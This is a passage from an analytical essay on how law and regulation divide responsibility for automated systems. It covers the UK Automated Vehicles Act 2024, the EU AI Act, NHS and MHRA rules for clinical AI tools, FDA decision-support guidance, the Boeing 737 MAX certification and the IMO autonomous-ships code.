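*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers a newer proposal that starts from what people are able to do. It identifies every group of parties that could together cause a particular action without needing a decision from anyone else, then removes any group that contains a smaller one with the same power. Parties under common control count as one. The analysis includes unusual ways of causing the action, such as updating the software, replacing a security credential or switching off a safeguard.

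Suppose a robotaxi asks a remote agent before passing a stopped school bus, and in normal use passes only if the agent says that the bus is not loading children. The manufacturer could release an update that stops the car from asking, so the smallest group that can make the car pass the bus is the manufacturer alone. The safety case should therefore not treat the agent as protection against a bad update.

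The two methods would work well together because a diagram of duties shows who ought to prevent harm, while an analysis of power shows who can. Comparing them could reveal mismatches, such as a doctor who has a duty to check ratings but no power to get more time, or a supplier who can change a car's software but has no duty to test the whole car. Wu and colleagues also distinguish power over an action from power over the official record of it. Cruise controlled both the robotaxi that dragged a woman in San Francisco and most of the evidence about the crash.

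Wu, Wang and Zhang's method has its own limits. They work for a security company, and their most detailed example models that company's protocol. In the ordinary route, five separately controlled parties must contribute before the protected action can happen, but replacing a certificate reduces the number to three. This shows why analysts should include maintenance and recovery procedures. However, the method cannot guarantee that they will find every hidden route, and it does not establish who should be held responsible for using one.

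## How road law moves responsibility from driver to company

Traffic law gives most of its duties to the driver, who must keep to the speed limit, stop at red lights and avoid cyclists. When software is driving, legislators must decide whether the person in the seat still counts as the driver and, if not, who takes over those duties. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* answers these questions in unusual detail. Much of the Act depends on regulations that ministers have not yet made, and no car can be authorised under it until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which is still a draft.

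### The self-driving test

Under section 1, a car passes the self-driving test if its designers intended a feature to let it travel autonomously and the car can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the car and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

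The condition about monitoring matters most. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have met it, because the car relied on a person to watch the road and brake. A robotaxi could meet it if its remote staff only respond to its requests for guidance, but not if it needs a remote driver to watch continuously.

The Secretary of State for Transport, the minister who grants authorisations, judges each car for use in particular places and conditions, so the same car could pass for motorways but fail for towns. Section 4 requires the authorisation to list those places and conditions, which gives the operational design domain legal force. The authorisation must also specify how people switch the feature on and off, and whether the feature needs somebody in the driving seat.

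### The companies that take over the driver's duties

Section 6 requires every authorised car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for making sure the car continues to pass the test. This will often be the manufacturer, since it can update the software. The entity must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the money should cover software updates for the life of the car and any penalties.

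If the car can travel with nobody ready to take control, section 12 lets the minister also require a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company could hold both roles, as Waymo does in practice in America. Section 53 makes it a crime to use such a car without a licensed operator, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

The companies face sanctions when a car commits a traffic infraction, which section 44 defines as anything that would be an offence, or incur a penalty charge, if a person were in control. Offences that depend on what a driver was thinking do not count, because the section treats this hypothetical driver's state of mind as unprovable.

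After an infraction, the minister can order the self-driving entity to prevent a repeat (section 34), make amends to other road users (section 35) or pay a penalty (section 36). The minister can also suspend the authorisation or change its conditions under section 8, and can do so temporarily on suspicion alone while investigating. One infraction is enough to permit any of these sanctions, even though a car can pass the test with an "acceptably low" risk of infractions. Companies will not know how strictly ministers will use these powers until one has used them a few times.

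These powers would have helped with Waymo's school bus problem. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when school buses were loading and unloading, and the company declined. A British minister who suspected a similar problem could have removed those hours from the authorisation without the company's agreement. American regulators learned about the problem from the media, whereas section 40 lets the minister require police and local councils to report incidents that could justify a sanction, even if nobody crashed.

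Dividing responsibility between two companies could be harder. Suppose a remote agent who works for the operator wrongly tells a car that a road is open, and the car drives into a closed street. The self-driving entity escapes sanctions only if the infraction was "wholly caused" by the operator's breach of its licensing requirements. If the software relied on the agent for a fact it should have checked, the entity could probably still be sanctioned. The licensing requirements do not exist yet, so it is unclear whether one wrong answer would breach them.

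### The person in the driving seat

Under the Act, the "user-in-charge" is a person who could take control of a self-driving car but is not controlling it (section 46). The Department for Transport explains that the user-in-charge must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat, but does not have to supervise the car and may look away from the road. They could watch a film on the car's built-in screen, which will switch off when they need to take over, but they may not use a mobile phone.

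Section 47 protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives. Under section 49 they still count as the driver for other purposes, so they can be convicted of being drunk or having no licence. Section 48 removes the protection in four situations:

- The car has properly demanded that the person take over, and the time for doing so has run out.
- The person has walked away from a car that is parked or stopped illegally.
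- Somebody has failed to pay a toll or road charge.
- The person has deliberately tampered with the car to use the feature where it is not authorised, or knows that somebody else has.

Section 54 makes it a separate offence to engage the feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state, for example because its tyres are bald.

This protection goes further than SAE International's description of Level 3, in which the person must respond to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. Section 48 has no exception for obvious failures, so a user-in-charge who keeps watching a film after a tyre bursts appears to keep their protection until the car has issued a takeover demand and the time to respond has run out.

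### One journey, minute by minute

Suppose a woman is going home in a car authorised to drive itself on motorways in dry weather. If the car issues a transition demand, she has ten seconds to respond.

| Time | What happens | Who answers for the driving | Sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00:00 | She drives onto the motorway | She does, as an ordinary driver | Existing traffic law |
| 17:05:00 | She engages the feature and starts a film | The self-driving entity | 34–36, 47 |
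| 17:20:00 | Rain begins, the film stops and the car issues a transition demand | The self-driving entity, because the car must still drive safely and legally | 7, 47 |
| 17:20:10 | The time runs out and the car alerts her again, but she does nothing | She loses her protection | 7, 48(1) |
| 17:20:11 | The car begins to slow to a stop in its lane | She can be prosecuted, unless the car handles her failure to respond unsafely | 7, 48(1), 48(2) |
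| 17:20:25 | A lorry hits the car from behind | It depends on how the car stopped and what she did | 48, 49 |

If the car stopped as its authorisation requires, she can be prosecuted, but the Act leaves some doubt about which offence she could be charged with. The Department for Transport describes her as responsible for the car's driving after the time for taking over runs out, including any consequences of not doing so. Section 49 seems narrower. It treats her as a driver who behaved as she did, but does not attribute the car's behaviour to her if she did not cause it. A court could quite easily find that a driver who ignored two alarms was careless. It is less clear that it could convict her of stopping dangerously on a motorway, because the software stopped the car.

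Now suppose the car stopped just beyond a bend when it could have reached the hard shoulder. If stopping there breached the requirement to deal safely with an unresponsive person, section 48(2) restores her protection. She only has to produce enough evidence of the breach to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The burden is heavier if the dispute is about timing. Under section 51 an accused driver has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, unless she relies on the car's unsafe response, that the ten seconds had not run out. The best evidence will be in the car's data, which the company may control. The minister Simon Lightwood (2025), in *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, told Parliament that insurers will need timestamped records of whether the system was active. Section 14 allows regulations requiring companies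 to share information with public authorities and with businesses such as insurers. The driver needs the same records, and the regulations should guarantee her access to them.

She could also respond quickly and still crash. If she takes the wheel after six seconds, she becomes the driver at once, although doing nothing would have protected her for four more seconds. Section 47 still protects her from an offence that results from what the car did earlier, provided she drove as well as anyone could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Drivers in experiments needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, so her protection depends largely on whether a court counts having just looked up from a film as one of the circumstances.

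Her protection is also in doubt if she was asleep. The Act requires a user-in-charge to be "in position to exercise control" but does not mention being awake. If a sleeping person is not in that position, she lost her protection when she fell asleep, which may have been long before the rain.

If the car had hit someone at 17:10, while she was watching her film as she was allowed to, neither she nor the company would have committed a driving offence. The self-driving entity would have faced the sanctions described above, and other criminal law might have applied to it. However, the Act does not create a corporate offence equivalent to dangerous driving.

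### Companies that hide safety information

The Act's most serious offences for companies concern what they tell the government. Under section 24, a company commits a crime if it gives the minister false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide such information when required. The prosecution does not have to prove intent to deceive, but the company has a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions. The offence carries a fine or, for individuals, up to five years in prison.

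Section 25 raises the maximum prison sentence to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Suppose a company, as Cruise did in 2023, left out of its report that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, and another of its cars later dragged and killed someone. A British prosecutor could argue that the company had concealed the risk of that kind of incident.

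Regulations may also require each company to nominate a person who is responsible for its safety information. Under section 26, that person is also guilty of the company's offence unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions themselves, and they cannot rely on the company's precautions. This could give a nominated executive a strong reason to question a reassuring report, but it could also make them a scapegoat if they lack the authority to obtain the facts. Section 27 partly addresses this by making senior managers liable if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

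### Investigators who do not assign blame

Sections 60 to 68 provide for statutory inspectors, who will be civil servants. They can demand data, search premises (usually with a warrant) and require the police to let them interview a witness before anyone else does. Obstructing them is a crime. Their purpose is to find causes and reduce risk. Their reports must not express an opinion on blame, although a finding may allow readers to infer it.

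American law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which probably encourages people to speak freely. The British Act leaves this to future regulations, so witnesses in Britain do not yet have the same assurance.

### What counts as safe enough

The Act requires ministers to frame the safety principles so that self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make British roads safer overall. The Department for Transport published its draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June. The draft proposes matching the safety of careful and competent drivers as the minimum standard.

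This is higher than the average standard of driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, had earlier consulted on three possible standards: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a car that is safer overall than the average driver. Respondents disagreed, so the Commissions recommended that ministers choose.

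The government also rejected a standard higher than "careful and competent". It argued that nobody has defined one, that it would go beyond the planned international rules, and that it could delay cars that would save lives. Respondents had suggested numerical targets, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government replied that Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce meaningful figures, that some police collision records are unreliable, and that collisions can only be counted after a car is on the road. The small number of cars is a strong reason, because measuring a death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

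The draft instead sets out ten principles for how a car should behave. It should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. It should take particular care around people such as cyclists and children, respond to emergency services and stay within its design limits. Its use should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. Comparisons with human drivers should use data that represents sober, attentive British drivers, so a company could not rely entirely on its record in Phoenix.

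Examiners can test behaviour before launch, which is a considerable advantage. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the country's training programme for driving examiners. But a car could pass every test and still make a rare mistake that no careful human would make, so the British government's assumption that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as them may not hold. Outcomes can mislead too. Waymo's injury record, for example, did not show that its cars were passing school buses. The annual monitoring that section 38 requires will therefore need to cover both behaviour and harm.

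Some respondents thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired, and that it could weaken public acceptance. Research by DG Cities, which the government cites, found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. Participants in six government workshops moderately supported "careful and competent" but found it ambiguous, and one suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark. One respondent warned that a higher standard might make cars seem too cautious and provoke aggressive driving from humans.

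The Institute of the Motor Industry objects that the draft has no competence requirements for the people who repair driverless cars and recalibrate their sensors (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*). Somebody has to write these requirements, because an independent garage could leave a camera misaligned and the self-driving entity might not find out until the car made a mistake. The government could reply that they belong in other rules, since the principles are about the car.

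The principles also leave out the handover to the user-in-charge. The government says this is because the principles help to decide whether a car can drive itself, and a handover happens when the car is about to stop doing so. Other rules will cover it. This makes legal sense, but a car could satisfy all ten principles and still hand over control badly. Section 7 requires the minister to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that people can perceive the demand to take over and have enough time to respond, but it does not specify how much time is enough.

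### The timetable

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft principles as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The principles were still a draft at the end of November, after MPs had debated driverless vehicles.

Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, said ministers would put the principles before Parliament in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation. Both Houses must approve them. The Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework. Because section 2 forbids any authorisation before the principles take effect, a delay to them would delay the rest of the framework.

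Parts of the UK's self-driving regime are already in operation. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that rules on permits for automated taxi and bus services came into force on 15 May 2026. Applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later.

### The United Nations regulation

Countries that work through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe share many technical rules for vehicles. One of these, Regulation 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop itself safely.

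A broader regulation on automated driving systems would require at least the safety of a "competent and careful human driver". The approval authority would examine the company as well as the car, and the company would have to provide three main things:

- **A safety management system.** The company must show how it identifies risks and manages them throughout the car's life.
- **A safety case.** It must present claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and the authority also examines whether its simulations and track and road tests are good enough to rely on.
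- **In-service reporting.** It must monitor the system on the road and report on its performance.

The regulation would make much of what UL 4600 recommends a condition of selling a car. It would also replace the fixed minimum handover time with a period that the manufacturer must justify in its safety case. Manufacturers could allow more time for a sleepy driver or a complicated junction, but they could also argue for less than ten seconds, so the authority would need the expertise to challenge their evidence.

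In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation, if adopted, to come into force in early 2027. Britain plans to link its own technical approval closely to the regulation. That approval would show that the car meets technical standards, and the separate authorisation under the Act would move legal responsibility to the company.

### Who answers in other countries

Other legal systems move less of the driver's responsibility to the company. A draft national traffic law appeared in China in August 2026. The table shows the rules of Shenzhen, a Chinese city whose own regulation took effect in 2022.

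| Place | Somebody is in the driving seat | Nobody is in the driving seat | Main legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The self-driving entity, until a transition demand expires | The self-driving entity and the licensed operator | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, sections 6, 12 and 47 |
| Germany | The person remains the driver but may look away | The vehicle's keeper, its manufacturer and a human "technical supervisor" have separate duties | Road Traffic Act, sections 1a, 1b and 1d–1f |
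| China (Shenzhen) | The driver | The owner or manager, who can recover compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash | Shenzhen regulation on intelligent connected vehicles |
| California | The person in the seat is the legal "operator" | Whoever engaged the system is the "operator", and police can send the manufacturer a notice of a traffic violation | Vehicle Code, section 38750, and Assembly Bill 1777 |
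| US federal law | States decide | States decide, but the manufacturer must meet vehicle standards and recall defective cars | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act |

American federal law mainly regulates the vehicle, while states license drivers and write traffic rules. This division works well when the driver and the vehicle are separate. With a robotaxi, an error in the driving software can be both a traffic violation under state law and a safety defect under federal law, as happened with Waymo and the school buses.

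### A sharp line and a gradual handover

Britain's Act sets a clear time when responsibility passes between the person and the company, but people regain control much more gradually. A ten-second limit would have been enough for the typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, but the slowest needed almost 26 seconds and would have lost legal protection about 16 seconds before taking control.

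German law draws a less definite line. The driver must take over when the car asks and when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used as intended. This encourages drivers to respond to a burst tyre, and lets courts consider what the driver could have noticed. It also makes it harder for drivers to know how much they may look away from the road, and after a crash almost any warning sign can seem obvious.

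The British approach is fairer to the person if the car can cope when nobody responds, because missing the demand then usually leads to an embarrassing stop rather than a crash. If the car can only stop in a fast lane, the ten-second countdown becomes the main protection, and a person who is slow to understand the scene could be blamed for a weakness in the design. Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. Ministers should therefore pay at least as much attention to how the car stops as to how long the countdown lasts.

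The Department for Transport has asked whether the period should vary with the situation and the person, and whether all cars should use similar signals. Common signals seem an easy improvement, since people who hire or borrow a car may never have seen its version of the warning.

### Driver assistance that needs constant supervision

The user-in-charge's protection does not apply in a Level 2 car, which steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission based the legal boundary on whether a person needs to monitor the driving. If the software misses a red light, the person is still the driver and can be prosecuted for failing to stop. They are not guaranteed ten seconds to take over, because the law expects them to be watching the road.

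The law is therefore strictest with people when they are watching a machine that rarely fails, which is the role they perform worst. A manufacturer has an incentive to keep its system just below the legal boundary for self-driving, because it can then sell an impressive system without becoming a self-driving entity, and its customers remain responsible for the driving.

Britain is trying to stop companies from confusing those customers. According to Simmons & Simmons, from 7 January 2027 companies may use eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving", only to market cars that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves. They can still describe a single function as "autonomous emergency braking". Section 79 of the Act also covers advertisements that avoid these terms but are likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself.

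Better names may correct what buyers believe when they collect the car. They will help less after the car has gone six months without a mistake, when even a driver who knows the rules may have stopped watching. A camera that checks the driver's attention, like the ones Uber installed after the Tempe crash, addresses that problem more directly.

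## How medicine, aviation and shipping divide the duties

British road law moves the driver's duties to a company once nobody has to watch the car. Hospitals, airlines and shipping companies mostly keep a person in charge, so the law must define what the manufacturer, the operator and the regulator each owe that person.

### The EU's split between provider and deployer

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers many sectors. It calls the manufacturer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer", and its heaviest duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. If a hospital in Lyon bought the diabetes tool, the tool would normally fall into that class. Software that informs treatment decisions normally needs an outside assessment before it can be sold in the EU as a medical device, and AI software that needs such an assessment counts as high-risk.

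Under Article 14, the provider must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop the tool. The provider builds in measures that allow this or tells the deployer what to arrange.

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the tool as the instructions describe, warn the provider about risks, stop using the tool if it appears dangerous, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

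This division makes sense because the provider understands the model and the hospital understands the clinic. But neither article requires anyone to measure how many wrong ratings the doctors catch, or to check whether they have time to question a rating. A court might decide that "support" includes time, but the Act does not define the word.

Under Article 25, a hospital takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Retraining the diabetes tool on local records would probably be a substantial modification if the retraining was not planned for in the original assessment and affected the tool's compliance with the Act. The hospital would then need its own risk management, technical documents and conformity assessment. The original provider would no longer be the provider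 of that version, but would have to share the information the hospital needed.

Cutting appointments from 15 minutes to 10 would not have this effect, because the software would stay the same. But the shorter appointments could make wrong ratings more dangerous than retraining would.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment. For high-risk AI inside products already covered by their own EU safety laws, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the hospital in Lyon has until then to comply.

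Cars and aircraft are largely outside the scheme. Article 2 leaves them to their own safety laws, and EU lawmakers need only take the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into account when they write new technical rules under those laws. They don't have to consider the deployer's duties in Article 26. A robotaxi company in Lyon would therefore have far fewer duties under the Act than the hospital does, even though its remote staff may have only seconds to oversee a decision.

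### One tool on its way to an English clinic

The AI Act does not apply in England, where the diabetes tool would go through several checks. The first is under medical device law, which sorts products by risk from Class I to Class III. The manufacturer of an ordinary Class I product declares that the product meets the rules and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). For higher classes, an approved body, usually a private company that the MHRA has authorised, examines the evidence. According to the law firm Reed Smith, Britain also accepts products with the EU's CE mark until 2028 or 2030, depending on the type.

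Much British medical software is in Class I. According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, new draft regulations would generally keep it there, whereas the EU currently puts such software in Class IIa. The same tool could therefore need an outside assessment in the EU but not in Britain. The gap may narrow, because the European Commission has proposed moving some software to a lower class.

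The National Health Service (NHS) adds two clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, which must manage clinical risks, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. Under NHS guidance, it must do this even if it has already followed ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices. DCB0160 requires the hospital to do similar work for its own wards and clinics.

The manufacturer and the hospital must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who approves the safety documents. At least two named people should therefore have considered how the tool could hurt someone.

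The hospital's analysis starts from the manufacturer's. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, requires the manufacturer's documents to be good enough for the hospital to make an informed risk assessment. Suppose the manufacturer's hazard log lists a falsely low rating for a patient with missing blood tests, and gives "the doctor reviews the record" as the safeguard. The hospital's officer should find out whether doctors can do that in a ten-minute appointment, because copying the entry into the hospital's log and signing it doesn't check whether the safeguard works.

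NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies need only "have regard to" the present versions of both standards, although the NHS describes DCB0129 as mandatory. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, which extends to IT suppliers and will probably apply to future versions. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, health organisations and safety officers. Every group wanted the standards to stay mandatory and identified gaps, including how to govern AI. Participants consistently thought that organisations that ignore the standards face too few consequences.

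Finally, the doctor owes the patient a duty of care whatever the software recommends. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what the doctor did, and whether that practice has a logical basis. With a new AI tool, there may be no settled practice to compare with, which is partly why Lawton and colleagues worry about clinicians becoming liability sinks.

The table shows how each party could reasonably think that somebody else had checked the most important point.

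| Party | What it checks | What it may assume another has checked |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Accuracy on test data, and hazards in the intended use | The hospital gives doctors time to question a rating |
| MHRA, for a Class I tool | That the manufacturer has registered the product | The manufacturer's declaration is correct |
| Hospital | Risks in its own clinics | A registered device is accurate for patients like its own |
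| Doctor | The patient in the room | The hospital would not have installed an unreliable tool |

The duty most likely to be missed is checking the tool's accuracy on the hospital's own patients. The manufacturer can test the tool on patients elsewhere, and the doctor sees too few heart attacks to notice a pattern. Only the hospital could compare several hundred of the tool's ratings with what later happened to its patients, and it may not realise that nobody else has done so.

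### When a doctor's review replaces the regulator's

American law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device because a doctor can check it. Under a 2016 statute, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

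In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a new interpretation of the law. It replaced a 2022 version that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, thought stricter than the law itself. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

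The FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, and that the FDA took the unusual step of issuing it without asking for public comment.

If the diabetes tool showed a doctor only the word "low", it would probably fail the criterion about independent review and remain a device. A version that listed the patient's results, the rule it applied and the studies behind the rule might pass, in which case the FDA would not have to review it. The manufacturer therefore has a good reason to make its software easier to understand.

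However, the criterion concerns what the manufacturer intends the doctor to do. In the experiments on automation bias, many doctors followed wrong advice even though they could see the evidence. If software qualifies for the exemption and busy doctors rarely read the reasons it gives, nobody independent has checked it before a patient is treated.

Britain has a similar rule for some software that listens to consultations. According to MHRA guidance quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, products intended only to transcribe or summarise a conversation, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as medical devices. A missing "not" in a summary could still change a patient's treatment, and catching the error depends on the reviewing doctor, who bought the product to save time.

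### What Britain plans to change

In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent commission to rethink these rules. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations a year later. Among respondents to its research, 73% doubted that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such a consultation are more likely than most to be dissatisfied, but the commission also identified specific weaknesses. For example, manufacturers self-declare many AI products as Class I, so the products' risks and benefits are poorly understood.

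The commission proposed that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators have distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital would list the risk controls each promises, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as HTN quotes it. For the diabetes tool, a contract could commit the manufacturer to reporting any drop in accuracy and the hospital to providing 15-minute appointments. Doctors would benefit only if the hospital kept its promise, because they would not normally be parties to the contract and could not easily enforce it.

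New AI models could also start with a restricted authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Selected hospitals would use these models under close supervision while collecting evidence for a fuller authorisation. The commission wants continuous monitoring of devices in use, safety information that the public can search, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines.

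Jennifer Dixon, who heads the commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, thinks the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI safely. That seems right, because the commission gives hospitals more to do, and those already short of clinic staff will struggle to staff a monitoring team.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). This does not yet change any hospital's duties. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the next steps: draft guidance on updates to AI devices by December 2026, a full timetable by spring 2027, and a consultation during 2027 on how to classify such devices. Draft regulations published in May would keep most software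 in Class I. The commission criticised that arrangement four months later, so the consultation will have to decide between the two positions.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Medical regulators face thousands of products, many from small companies. Aviation regulators deal with only a few new airliners and spend years on each, but they also depend on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules, while Boeing continues to pay them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general.

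The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by changing the angle of the horizontal surface at the tail. The original version worked only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The new version relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle of the oncoming air.

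When Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that pilots would recognise the unexpected trim within seconds, pull back on the controls, trim the nose up again and, if necessary, switch off the electric trim. Because it relied on pilots to do this, Boeing did not rate the failure as catastrophic in normal flight, and using only one sensor seemed acceptable.

The NTSB examined this assumption in a 2019 report on Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the trim as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. In both accidents, a faulty sensor also set off airspeed and altitude warnings and made the control column shake, which warns of a stall. The pilots had to work out which of several alarms mattered while the nose kept going down.

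Boeing had some evidence that the assumption was unsafe. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House transport committee, reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and found the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

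The FAA group that decides pilot training also did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. In March 2016 Boeing asked the group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed, believing that the software operated only in rare high-speed conditions. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about the extension. A jury acquitted the only one of the two pilots who stood trial.

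On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but their report left out both this step and the shaking of the control column, so the maintenance staff lacked the facts that best explained the danger.

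The FAA then told airlines how pilots should respond. That December, the agency estimated that without a software fix, the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying and continued to rely on pilots while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the electric trim, as the instructions required, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel enough to raise the nose. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

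Boeing relied on pilots when it rated the hazard from MCAS, and the FAA relied on Boeing's rating. Airlines relied on FAA-approved training, but the Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

### What the 2020 reform changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can operate a critical function without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate its findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond. It also approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the Act penalises managers who interfere with them.

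These changes address what went wrong with MCAS fairly directly but leave delegation in place, and there is a case for keeping it. A committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective, and US airlines had an excellent safety record during the decades when the FAA relied on it. The FAA would also need many more specialists to do the work itself, and most of them now work for manufacturers.

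The committee's argument is weakest for new kinds of automation. Delegation works well when the manufacturer's staff apply a settled rule, such as how much load a wing must bear, because an FAA engineer can review their calculation. It is much less settled how quickly a frightened crew will understand an unfamiliar failure, and a manufacturer that wants to avoid expensive simulator training has an incentive to estimate optimistically. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed such training.

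### A ship's master on land

Shipping has traditionally concentrated responsibility in the master, the person in command of a ship. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, kept that principle in the code it adopted on 21 May 2026 for autonomous ships, which may have nobody on board. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the master retains overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from land.

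People monitor or control such a ship from a remote operations centre. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that if anyone is on board, the master should be too. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, may treat the remote centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge. It may also consider the existing international training standards for seafarers when it decides what qualifications the centre's staff need, which leaves it considerable freedom.

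Everyone responsible for managing the ship, on board or remotely, should be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it if necessary, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships*. This resembles Article 14 of the AI Act, but there is usually more time to act at sea. A cargo ship may have many minutes to avoid another vessel in mid-ocean, but far less time in a crowded strait.

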